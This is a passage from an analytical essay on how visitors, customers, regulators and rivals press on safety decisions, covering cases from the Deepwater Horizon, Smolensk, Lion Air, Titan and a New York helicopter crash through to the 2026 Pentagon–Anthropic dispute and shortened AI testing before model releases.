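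Hopkins (2011) argues in *Management walk-arounds* that the visitors made a common mistake. Managers on such tours tend to look for "slips, trips and falls" and overlook the hazards that could destroy the whole installation. His conference paper on the same visit, *Management Walks Arounds*, adds that all four had been drilling engineers or rig managers. He thinks that if they had paid attention to the signs that the well was flowing, they would "almost certainly" have recognised them and stopped the work.

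According to the presidential commission on the oil spill, the tour reached the drillers' cabin in the late afternoon, while the crew was puzzling over a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. One of the Transocean executives sensed the confusion and suggested that the rig's manager, who was showing the visitors round, stay behind to help. The tour then moved on. The crew eventually accepted an explanation for the odd readings and treated the test as a success, although it had failed.

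Hopkins is probably too confident about what the executives would have noticed. BP's representatives on the rig and Transocean's drillers were experienced too, and they misread the same test with more time to study it. But an outsider has no explanation to defend, and might have asked why a sealed well was showing any pressure at all. Understandably, nobody did, because a visitor can spot a loose handrail without help but has to study gauges and question busy people to see that a well is flowing. The executives had also come to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a day's work, a record that was little guide to the risk of a blowout.

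Besides missing a chance to help, the visit had the rig's manager guiding a tour when his crew needed help with the most important test of the day. The executive who sent him back was right, but it would have been better to ask before the tour which decisions the crew had to make that afternoon and keep the manager free for them.

### A general in the cockpit

A Polish air force jet carrying President Lech Kaczyński and 95 other people tried to land in thick fog at Smolensk, Russia, on 10 April 2010. He was on his way to a ceremony for the Polish officers whom the Soviet secret police had murdered at Katyn in 1940. The jet hit trees short of the runway, and everyone on board died.

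In January 2011, the Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body that investigates crashes in several former Soviet states, concluded that General Andrzej Błasik, the commander of the Polish air force, had been in the cockpit until the crash. It concluded that his presence put psychological pressure on the captain to keep descending. The committee also thought the captain expected the president to react badly if they diverted.

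Poland's investigators published their own report that July. They also concluded that the general was in the cockpit, but they found no sign that he had ordered the crew to land and did not list his presence among the causes. They blamed the crew for descending too fast and too low without seeing the ground, and for climbing away too late. They also cited poor training in the air force unit and Russian controllers who had told the crew the jet was on the correct path when it was not. The Russian-led report had largely cleared the controllers. Each side was easier on its own country's people, which is a reason to be wary of both reports.

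The evidence about the general is thin. In 2012 Polish forensic experts attributed to the co-pilot some words that investigators had thought were the general's, but a later analysis for prosecutors again put him in the cockpit. Even if he said nothing, the crew could hardly have ignored him, because he commanded the air force they served in, but a recording can't show how much his presence influenced them.

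The evidence about another visitor, the foreign ministry's head of protocol, is clearer. The recorder picked up the captain telling this official that they would not manage to land in these conditions. The official later came back and said the president had not yet decided what to do next. Whether to divert was the captain's decision, but the people around him were treating it as the president's. The captain also knew what could follow a refusal. In 2008 he had been the co-pilot on a flight whose captain refused, for safety reasons, to take President Kaczyński into Tbilisi during the war in Georgia. The president publicly criticised the pilot who refused, and a member of parliament from the president's party asked prosecutors to investigate. The defence minister later gave that pilot a medal, but his former co-pilot could reasonably have remembered the criticism better.

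Even with the president still in the cabin, keeping the general out of the cockpit would have let the crew discuss the fog without a senior officer listening. A ban on messages from the cabin would have kept the question of what the president wanted from coming up during the approach.

### The extra pilot on Lion Air

Clearing everyone else out of the cockpit can also remove somebody useful. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat. A faulty sensor kept triggering MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the off-duty pilot worked out what was wrong and told the crew to cut power to the motor moving the tail. They did, and the jet landed safely. Indonesian investigators confirmed that a third pilot was in the cockpit, but the public account of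 what he said is second-hand.

The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft without the spare pilot. They faced the same fault, did not cut the power, and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The first captain had reported some of the warnings he saw but not the switches that had solved the problem, so the spare pilot's most useful contribution never reached the second crew.

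The spare pilot could help because he knew the aircraft and had nothing else to do, while the two pilots were struggling with the controls and several alarms. General Błasik was a pilot too, so expertise alone does not explain the difference. Unlike Błasik, the spare pilot had no authority over the crew's careers and no ceremony to attend, and the crew were free to ignore his advice.

Even a qualified visitor can be a danger. In October 2023 an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat of a Horizon Air jet tried to shut down both engines, and the crew stopped him. Such cases are extremely rare, but they are a good reason to let the captain refuse anyone access to the cockpit.

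### What the cockpit rules allow

US airline rules deal separately with what people do in a cockpit and who may enter it. The sterile cockpit rule, 14 CFR 121.542, bans non-essential activity during taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruising. The FAA adopted the rule in 1981, after accidents such as the 1974 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 72 people. The pilots had been chatting about politics and used cars during the approach.

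An airline may not give its pilots tasks unrelated to safety during these phases, and a captain may not permit anything that could distract them. The regulation's examples include meals, non-essential conversation and announcements pointing out the sights. A captain who gave a running commentary while preparing for a dangerous manoeuvre, as Waddle did, would be breaking the rule. Pilots may still talk about safety, and a visitor who notices smoke should tell them.

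The 10,000 feet counts from sea level, so the rule gave little protection from the passenger in the Aspen cockpit.

A companion rule, 14 CFR 121.547, restricts who may enter an airline cockpit. Crew members and government inspectors on duty may enter, but an ordinary passenger would need permission from the captain, the airline's management and the FAA. This protects a captain who doesn't want to offend an important passenger, because management and the FAA must also agree, and they aren't there for the passenger to charm or bully. In an emergency, the captain can also remove anyone from the cockpit for safety.

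The protection is weaker for other flights. The table's middle column covers charters in smaller aircraft, including business jets like the one at Aspen.

| | Airline | Small-aircraft charter | Private flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on distraction in critical phases | Yes | Yes, under 14 CFR 135.100 | No equivalent rule |
| List of who may enter the cockpit | Yes | No equivalent list | No |
| Who decides about a passenger in the spare seat | Captain, airline and FAA | Captain and company | Pilot |

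The customer is therefore most likely to sit with the crew on flights where one customer may be paying for the whole aircraft. A charter company can prevent this by reserving the spare cockpit seat for its own staff, as Avjet did after the Aspen crash. On a small private aircraft, the passenger may have to sit next to the pilot. The pilot can explain before starting the engine that conversation will stop during take-off and landing, unless the passenger sees another aircraft or something wrong.

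### A procedure for visits

Before the collision, the Navy's instructions on guests did not cover how many could be in the control room, or which manoeuvres a captain could perform for them. In 2003 the Pacific submarine force issued detailed rules, which the NTSB described with approval. Nobody has shown that the rules prevented a collision, but they are easy to implement and address most of what went wrong, so other operators could adapt them.

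**When visitors should leave.** The operator should list the steps where a mistake could be fatal, and have visitors leave before the crew starts preparing for any of them. On the submarine Greeneville, the crew made its worst errors during the preparations, several minutes before surfacing. The submarine force now requires captains to submit a written schedule of the main events, and a senior commander checks whether the manoeuvres suit the area.

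The schedule should also state what the crew will drop if the visit runs late. The Greeneville's plan could have included a rule to cancel the emergency surfacing if the first demonstration had not started by 12:45. The captain could then have pointed to that rule, and the guests would have known about it before they boarded. A trip that exists only for visitors needs more care, because cancelling the demonstration seems to defeat the trip's purpose. The Navy had a rule against such trips in 2001, but senior officers let the Greeneville make one anyway. Any exception should require approval from someone who is neither hosting the visitors nor hoping to please them.

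The submarine force's rules allow up to 24 visitors, including escorts from outside the crew. For every four to eight guests, one crew member must serve as an escort and have no other duties during the trip. The person in charge of the operation should not also host the visitors. Waddle, the captain of the USS Greeneville, hosted guests, gave commentary and operated the periscope within half an hour, and the rig manager on the Deepwater Horizon was leading a tour during a critical test.

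Anyone who can affect the crew's careers, even an expert, should stay out of the room during critical steps unless they have a job to do there. If a senior officer is there to supervise, everyone should know it beforehand, including the officer. Brandhuber outranked Waddle and had doubts about the pace, but he treated them as something to discuss later.

**Where visitors stand.** The operator can mark an area on the floor for visitors and have the crew check that they can still see every screen and reach every control with people standing there. Putting visitors in another room with a video link is safer. When a submarine crew prepares for periscope depth, the Navy recommends taking guests to the dining area, where they can watch a film or the view through the periscope. The person in charge will still know that people are watching, so the escort should provide the commentary and the link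 should carry no sound back to the control room.

Visitors should put their questions to the escort and hold them until any critical step is over. But if they see something dangerous, they should tell the nearest crew member at once. The escort should explain this at the start, because visitors won't necessarily assume it. When an Air Ontario jet crashed on take-off at Dryden, Canada, in 1989, killing 24 people, two off-duty airline captains in the cabin had seen snow on the wings and told nobody.

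Executives should ask about hazards that could kill everyone on the site. On a drilling rig, they could ask which test shows that the well is sealed, what result would make the crew stop, and whether anyone disagrees about the readings. They should ask these questions before or after the test, not while the crew is running it, and should avoid asking how soon the job will be finished. If the answers are confused, an executive can ask the crew to stop until they have resolved the matter, but should not settle it by telling them to carry on.

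Anyone working at a station should be able to have visitors removed from the room by saying an agreed phrase, and the escort should act on it without asking the person in charge. The Greeneville's technician did not want to interrupt his captain. In the sonar room, an off-duty operator who had come back for his jacket told the NTSB that he had asked the guests to leave, but a crew should not have to rely on someone with no official duty to step in.

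The escort can have the visitors practise leaving once, early in the visit, so that nobody takes offence when they are asked to leave for a real reason. If an important guest refuses to go, the crew should delay the next step until the guest has left. Visitors should not be admitted during an operation that cannot pause, such as an aircraft's approach to landing.

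## Carrying passengers whom safety rules do not protect

Airline passengers rely on regulators, who certify the aircraft, license the pilots and can ground the company. Some people pay to ride in more dangerous vehicles without that protection. In commercial spaceflight, Congress has barred the US regulator from making most rules about the safety of the people on board. Other operators have avoided existing rules by relabeling their passengers or flights.

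In these cases the passengers' money and wish to go still push the operator towards going, but no outsider can refuse permission, and the operator doesn't have to show anyone that the vehicle is safe. On the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers lost the argument partly because they had to prove that the boosters would fail. Staff at an unregulated operator are always in that position, since the trip goes ahead unless somebody can make the case against it.

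### Space flight participants

US law calls a paying passenger on a commercial spacecraft a *space flight participant*. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, the operator must tell participants in writing about the risks and the safety record of that type of vehicle. It must also tell them, before taking any money, that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Participants must then consent in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operator informing space flight participant of risk* requires the operator to list each known hazard that could cause death or serious injury and to state that unknown hazards exist. Someone without special training must be able to understand this disclosure.

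The FAA licenses launches and can make rules to protect the public. But it can regulate a vehicle's design and operation to protect the people on board only after something has gone wrong. It may restrict a feature or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on a commercial human spaceflight, or that contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of death or serious injury. Congress introduced this limit in 2004 for eight years and has since changed the end date eight times. It now expires on 1 January 2028, according to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*.

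A 2015 law required the operator and the participant to waive claims against each other, according to an FAA presentation. This reduces the operator's share of the loss from an accident, which makes a risk easier to accept. The effect may be small, because a launch company that killed its passengers would still lose a vehicle and probably most of its customers.

### The Titan's "mission specialists"

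The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, which lies about 3,800 metres down. All five people on board died: three passengers, an expert on the wreck, and the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was chief executive of the operator, OceanGate. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the deaths preventable and attributed them mainly to OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice.

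Each passenger had paid $250,000, according to The Jerusalem Post, or $750,000 for three seats. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) cites a customs declaration that valued the submersible and its launch system at about $4.2 million. Six dives with three paying passengers each would have brought in $4.5 million, more than the equipment's declared value.

OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists". The name mattered because scientific personnel on an oceanographic research vessel do not legally count as passengers, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scientific personnel*. The specialists could help with chores such as cleaning storage areas and fetching tools, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. Salina Post (2025) reports that former specialists and employees told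 the Coast Guard that people took part "purely for a ride". Rush received many warnings about the classification and boasted that he would "buy a congressman" if anyone challenged him.

According to The Maritime Executive's account of the NTSB's findings, the Coast Guard would have inspected Titan more closely if it had treated it as a passenger vessel. Oversight was also limited because Titan dived in international waters and no country had registered it. In 2019 OceanGate began to register an earlier version in the Bahamas, which requires a classification society (a private body that checks vessels against technical standards) to approve submersibles. OceanGate dropped the application after learning of the requirements. Canada's transport department knew that Titan was operating from St John's but not that it was unregistered, and never inspected it. Other Canadian departments had dealt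 with the company since 2019, but the departments did not share information. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2026) had found the same failure in earlier investigations.

At OceanGate, a Mission Director was supposed to have authority over each dive. The Coast Guard found that the company's leaders let financial shortfalls, customers' expectations and operational demands override that authority. The company also fired senior staff, and the threat of dismissal discouraged others from raising safety concerns. A former employee filed a whistleblower complaint in 2018, but OSHA did not investigate it in time. The Coast Guard thinks early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up the Titanic trips. Protecting people who object matters more when no inspector is likely to find the problem without them.

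Passengers could reasonably have found it reassuring that Rush shared the danger. His willingness to do so was good evidence that he believed in the submersible, but it did little to show that the vessel was safe. OceanGate had never confirmed that the finished carbon-fibre cylinder was as strong as its design assumed, so it did not know how many dives the hull would survive. The company relied on an acoustic system to warn of a failing hull, but had not tested whether the warning would come early enough for the submersible to surface.

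Canada has since begun to address the gap. In April 2026 its transport department issued a bulletin on passenger submersibles, including new requirements to report dives. The Transportation Safety Board pointed out that such bulletins are not enforceable and recommended making international guidelines compulsory for every crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, operates there or uses a Canadian support ship.

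### Tourists on a photography flight

On 11 March 2018, a helicopter carrying five passengers over New York with its doors open lost power and came down in the East River. It rolled over and all five passengers drowned, but the pilot escaped. Liberty Helicopters operated the flight for NYONair, which sold such trips under the name FlyNYON.

Federal rules exempt aerial photography from many of the requirements for commercial air tours. The FAA intended the exemption, which dates from 1964, for work such as surveying and news-gathering, but the two companies applied it to tourists with smartphones. The NTSB's *Inadvertent Activation of the Fuel Shutoff Lever and Subsequent Ditching* (2019) reports that NYONair's training manual told staff to avoid the words "tour" and "sightseeing", and to watch for "anyone with a badge". Classifying the flights as photography also helped the companies commercially,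 because it exempted them from New York's requirement that operators cut sightseeing flights by half. That cut had led Liberty to lay off about a third of its staff. AVweb's *Stop Doors-Off Helo Flights* reports that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, accused the companies of "knowingly exploiting a loophole".

Each passenger wore a harness designed to stop construction workers and others from falling. A strap called a tether ran from the back of the harness to the helicopter, with a screw-locked metal clip at each end. Liberty's pilots preferred another type of harness, which fitted small passengers better and could put one clip within the wearer's reach. In January 2018 a pilot delayed a flight because a passenger's harness was falling off. NYONair's chief executive replied by email that "the pilot may not query about the harness". He said the law required only seat belts and the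 existing harnesses were just as legal and safe.

No rule covered harnesses, so the pilots had nothing to cite in reply. Liberty's chief pilot told them they could still question anything, and legally each pilot had the final say over the flight. But NYONair was Liberty's biggest customer, and NYONair's chief executive was the son of Liberty's director of operations. The NTSB concluded that Liberty's managers had let NYONair's chief executive influence core parts of how Liberty controlled these flights.

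FAA inspectors had also noticed the problem. In October 2017, two of them saw passengers in harnesses during a routine visit to Liberty, and one considered the operation "very unorthodox". They and their colleagues reviewed the regulations, agreed that these were photography flights, and concluded that they could check little except the use of seat belts for take-off and landing. After the crash, the FAA decided that the flight had been an air tour. Classifying the flights correctly might not have been enough, though, because inspectors also had little guidance on checking such tours.

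Some people at both companies were trying to improve the equipment. At a pilots' meeting on 7 March 2018, attended by NYONair's chief executive, participants agreed to buy tethers and cutting tools that were easier to use. Nobody had ordered them when the helicopter crashed four days later.

### The argument from consent

Operators often defend such trips by saying that adults may take risks with their own lives. This argument requires that the passenger knows the risk, chooses it freely, and is the only one harmed if the trip goes wrong. If all three are true, a regulator that forbids the trip is imposing its own risk tolerance on the passenger.

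#### Does the passenger know the risk?

Spaceflight comes closest to satisfying this premise, because the operator has to disclose the hazards and the vehicle's record. But nobody can give a reliable probability of death for a vehicle that has flown only a few times. Participants can still consent to that uncertainty if they understand that the operator doesn't know the risk either.

The Titan passengers had worse information. The Coast Guard found that Rush had presented the submersible as indestructible, based on unconfirmed safety margins. Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, reports that people had repeatedly warned him about the danger. Passengers needed to hear those warnings more than anything else, but even specialists may not have known of them. The Otago Daily Times' *Scathing report finds Titan sub disaster was preventable*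 quotes the daughter of Paul-Henri Nargeolet, the expert who died on board, saying he "didn't know any of that", though she may not have known everything he had heard.

The safety record could mislead them too. OceanGate numbered the fatal dive 88. Even if the earlier dives had all been alike, 87 dives without a death would be statistically compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 30 per dive. But the dives differed, because OceanGate had replaced a damaged hull cylinder after 2019 and some dives did not go to the Titanic. The Canadian investigators also concluded that damage to the final hull had probably accumulated with each dive, which would have made the next dive more dangerous even as the safety record improved.

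The passengers could see that the helicopter had no doors and knew they might fall out, but the danger of being unable to get out was hidden from them. Their safety video described a "quick release clip" that their harnesses didn't have, and showed someone easily cutting a different kind of tether. When the companies' staff had tried cutting the real tethers while holding them in front of their bodies, they took three to ten seconds. NYONair's lead pilot in New York needed more than 30 seconds. The helicopter turned upside down about 11 seconds after touching the water. The passengers in the back could not reach their own tethers, and the cabin camera recorded one of them asking "how do I cut this?"

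#### Does the passenger choose freely?

Nobody forced any of these passengers to go. All of them were on leisure trips, and people with $250,000 to spend on a dive presumably had other ways to enjoy themselves. The claim that they took the risk voluntarily is therefore much stronger than it would be for an employee who might lose a job by refusing.

However, free choice should include a chance to change one's mind. Spaceflight passengers learn before they pay that the government has not certified the spacecraft, when it is still easy to decline. The helicopter passengers watched the safety video at the terminal, when they had already come to fly. On Titan, people could enter and leave only through the front dome, which the crew bolted shut from outside. On the last dive, the crew closed the dome at 08:24 and paused for five minutes at 08:59 to consider the safety of the operation. Any passenger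 who had second thoughts during that pause would have had to ask the crew to remove the bolts while everybody waited.

Alcohol can also weaken consent. The helicopter's front-seat passenger was intoxicated, though a witness who had smelled alcohol on his breath did not think he seemed drunk. The NTSB could not determine whether alcohol contributed to the accident.

#### Is the passenger the only one harmed?

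This premise fails most clearly for the helicopter. The loose end of the front passenger's tether caught on a floor lever and cut off the engine's fuel, and four other passengers died as a result. People on the ground were in danger too. The pilot could have glided to Central Park, but it was crowded, so he chose the river, which put his tethered passengers in the water.

After Titan vanished, 11 ships and four aircraft searched about 12,000 square nautical miles of the Atlantic. One ship damaged its remotely operated vehicle while trying to get it to the seabed. The passengers cannot consent to such danger on behalf of the searchers, who can accept it themselves as part of their work. Nor can the passengers pay the public's share of the search costs.

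The premise is more accurate for spaceflight, because separate rules protect the public. Crew members still face the danger, and they too must receive written notice that the government has not certified the vehicle. A 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed one crew member and injured another. The argument does not apply at all to people at risk who never bought a ticket, and many of the people an AI system affects are in that position.

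Even if all three premises hold, they are only a reason to let the passenger go, and they don't excuse the operator from taking cheap precautions. For example, accepting the risk of engine failure for the sake of a photograph does not mean accepting a cutting tool that barely works.

### When light rules make sense

Detailed rules can do harm in a young industry. Regulators have little experience to base them on, and a rule that requires today's best design may prevent a better one. In the U.S. Code's *Commercial Space Launch Activities*, Congress finds that standards should change as the industry matures, so that they neither stifle technology nor expose people to avoidable risks. Heavy oversight also does not guarantee safety. NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights despite its extensive reviews.

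The record so far offers some support for light rules. As of May 2025, no commercial spaceflight had killed a participant or a member of the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. But there have been too few flights to show that the risk is low.

It is harder to say when an industry stops being young. In September 2023 the FAA told Congress that it believed it and the industry were ready to move to a new safety framework (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The research organisation RAND concluded the same year that the limit on rules should expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2023). Congress extended the limit anyway. In April 2025 an industry committee found the existing arrangements appropriate because the industry "remains in an early development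 phase", according to a newer edition of the same report. The committee's members know the technology well, but operators also benefit if their industry is considered "early" for as long as possible.

The argument that the industry is young is much weaker for the other two cases. Helicopter tours were an old business, and commercial submersibles had a strong safety record under established standards. Only Titan's carbon-fibre hull was new, and OceanGate used that to justify departing from the standards without replacing them with anything comparable.

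A regulator can require evidence of safety without prescribing a design. An independent reviewer might have asked OceanGate how many dives the hull would last and which test showed it. OceanGate could not have answered, but another company with a carbon-fibre hull might be able to. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's investigation, called for stronger oversight and "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts", according to the BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*. gCaptain reports that the investigation recommended a clearer route to certification for novel submersibles.

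Where safety rules are light, companies should also have to report near misses. The FAA's power to act after a dangerous event in space is of little use if it never hears about the event. In 2022 people on Titan heard a loud bang as it came up from a dive, and the hull's strain readings shifted afterwards. A regulator who knew this could have stopped the dives without a better understanding of carbon fibre.

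### The duty that passengers do have

Even on lightly regulated flights, passengers on US aircraft have one relevant duty under a federal rule, 14 CFR 91.11, which forbids anyone to assault, threaten, intimidate or interfere with a crew member performing duties aboard an aircraft in operation. A passenger who grabs the controls or threatens the pilot for turning back breaks this rule.

The rule against interference covers little of the pressure that affects a decision to fly. The Aspen customer complained by telephone, through other people, before he boarded. NYONair's chief executive sent his emails from the ground. A passenger who sighs, mentions the cost of the trip or politely asks for one more try hasn't clearly interfered with anyone. The front-seat passenger in New York unknowingly shut off the engine while sitting where the company had put him and taking part in the activity it had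 sold him.

The rule mainly protects the crew from unruly people. It does not require passengers to tell the crew they have been drinking, for example. Another regulation forbids pilots from carrying anyone who appears intoxicated, but Liberty had not trained its pilots to recognise intoxication. Operators can partly fill this gap with booking terms that require passengers to accept a cancellation without argument and to send any complaint to someone other than the pilot.

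### What to disclose and what to ask

An operator that no regulator inspects should tell passengers so in one plain sentence. One model is the statement in the FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, a draft guide for space companies, that the US government "has not certified" the vehicle as safe for carrying people. OceanGate could have written that no government or classification society had approved its submersible, and NYONair that nobody had approved its harness for use in aircraft. If a label such as "mission specialist" removes legal protection, the operator should tell the passenger which protection it removes.

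The rest of the disclosure should cover facts that could change a sensible person's mind. Each also suggests a question for the passenger.

| What the operator should disclose | What the passenger should ask |
|---|---|
| Who outside the company has inspected the vehicle, and what they did not check | May I read the report? |
| How many trips this vehicle has made under the same conditions, and every serious fault | What went wrong most recently, and what did you change? |
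| Tests that are missing, and how long critical parts should last | How do you know that this part will survive today's trip? |
| Safety objections from staff or outside experts, with the company's answers | Did anyone who objected leave the company? |
| Who can cancel the trip, and the limits they use | When did you last cancel, and did the customers get their money back? |
| How to escape, and how long it takes an untrained person | May I try it now? |

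Companies will be reluctant to publish objections, and some objections will be mistaken. Printing the company's answer beside each objection lets readers judge. A company that can't write a convincing answer also learns before the trip that the objection may be right.

The last question in the table is the easiest to test. After the crash, NYONair adopted a harness with a quick release and made passengers demonstrate that they could free themselves from a practice tether. A similar test before March 2018 would have exposed the problem to everyone present. Testing what passengers can do is also more informative than collecting signatures, which show only that they received a form.

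Space companies must let participants ask questions before they consent, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Mandates Risk Waivers for Space Tourists' Cosmic Rides*. Other passengers should question an engineer or pilot, as well as the sales staff, before they pay. They should also insist on terms that guarantee a full refund if the operator cancels for safety. Without that guarantee, a passenger could lose a lot of money if a careful pilot cancels, and so may press the pilot to go.

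## Who presses on the release of advanced AI systems

An AI company's *release decision* is its decision to make a model, the trained software behind a product such as a chatbot, available to the public, selected customers or its own staff. The company largely judges for itself whether the model is ready, much as OceanGate did with its submersible. But far more people have an interest in the AI company's decision, including some very powerful ones. Some want the model sooner or with fewer limits, and others want it later. Most of the well-documented disputes of 2025 and 2026 concern the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

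### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

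Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the defence department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 he met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 17:00 on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

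Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 15:47 the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater".

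In the Pentagon's view, a supplier had tried to control the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the company had asked for an approval role in operations and had become hostile through the press. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a restriction. Before Michael wrote any of this, Amodei had said in his public refusal on 26 February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage restrictions. She noted that the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor shut the model down.

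The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, so losing it alone would have been a modest penalty for Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors was a much heavier penalty. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

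### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Interim decision | 26 March: blocks the designation and the ban on federal use | 8 April: leaves the designation in force during the case |
| Main decision | 27 August: finds the government's actions unlawful and blocks them permanently | 25 September: upholds the designation by two votes to one |
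| Appeal | Government's appeal, begun on 2 April, still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The California appeal has been on hold for much of this time, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In Washington, the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The rehearing request was still pending two days later, and Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force for the purchases it covers.

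Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and wanted to make "a public example" of it. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

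The appeals court saw the same events differently. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority blamed the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's public statements. The majority also thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could therefore influence it, with or without malice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

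The difference between the statutes explains only part of this disagreement, because the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. His ultimatum gives some support to the appeals court's reading, since he tied the designation to the contract terms and not to anything Amodei had told a newspaper. But that reading should not reassure anyone who has to make a release decision, because it means that a customer imposed a very large loss on a supplier for keeping two safety limits. Under the US rule for truck drivers, this would not count as coercion, because the limits were Anthropic's own and not a regulator's.

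The underlying dispute is over who decides whether a product is fit for a lawful purpose. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. On the other side, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

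Aircraft makers also restrict how customers may use their products. The flight manual of the jet that crashed at Aspen prohibited using the spoilers with the landing gear down, and that did not amount to a veto over the charter company's flights. However, a regulator approves an aircraft's limits, whereas Anthropic wrote its own, so the Pentagon had a reasonable objection to accepting them. It could have responded by buying from another company, which even Lin agreed it was free to do. By June it had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk.

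### Rivals and the time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for earlier models. People who had done the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Both accounts could be true. Automated tests are faster, and shorter testing is not always worse. But someone who had tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automation does little to find an ability that nobody has thought to test for. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, also said that month that it had relatively little time to examine OpenAI's o3 model before release.

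In the same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the published policy on what it tests for and what it must do before a release. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective.

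Anthropic made a larger change to its framework on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Since 2023, the framework had committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

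Suppose four companies can each build a similar unsafe model, and each has an 80% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody releases one is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If one company is certain to hold its model back, that chance rises only to 51%. Kaplan's argument is fairly strong if the first release does all the damage. It is weaker if each release adds its own harm, because that company's caution cuts the expected number of unsafe releases by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6. Every company can also make this argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop.

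Competition explains Anthropic's change of framework better than pressure from the Pentagon does, and it is the reason Anthropic gave. The new framework coincided with Hegseth's demand but did not give him what he had asked for, and Amodei rejected the demand two days later.

### Investors and long contracts

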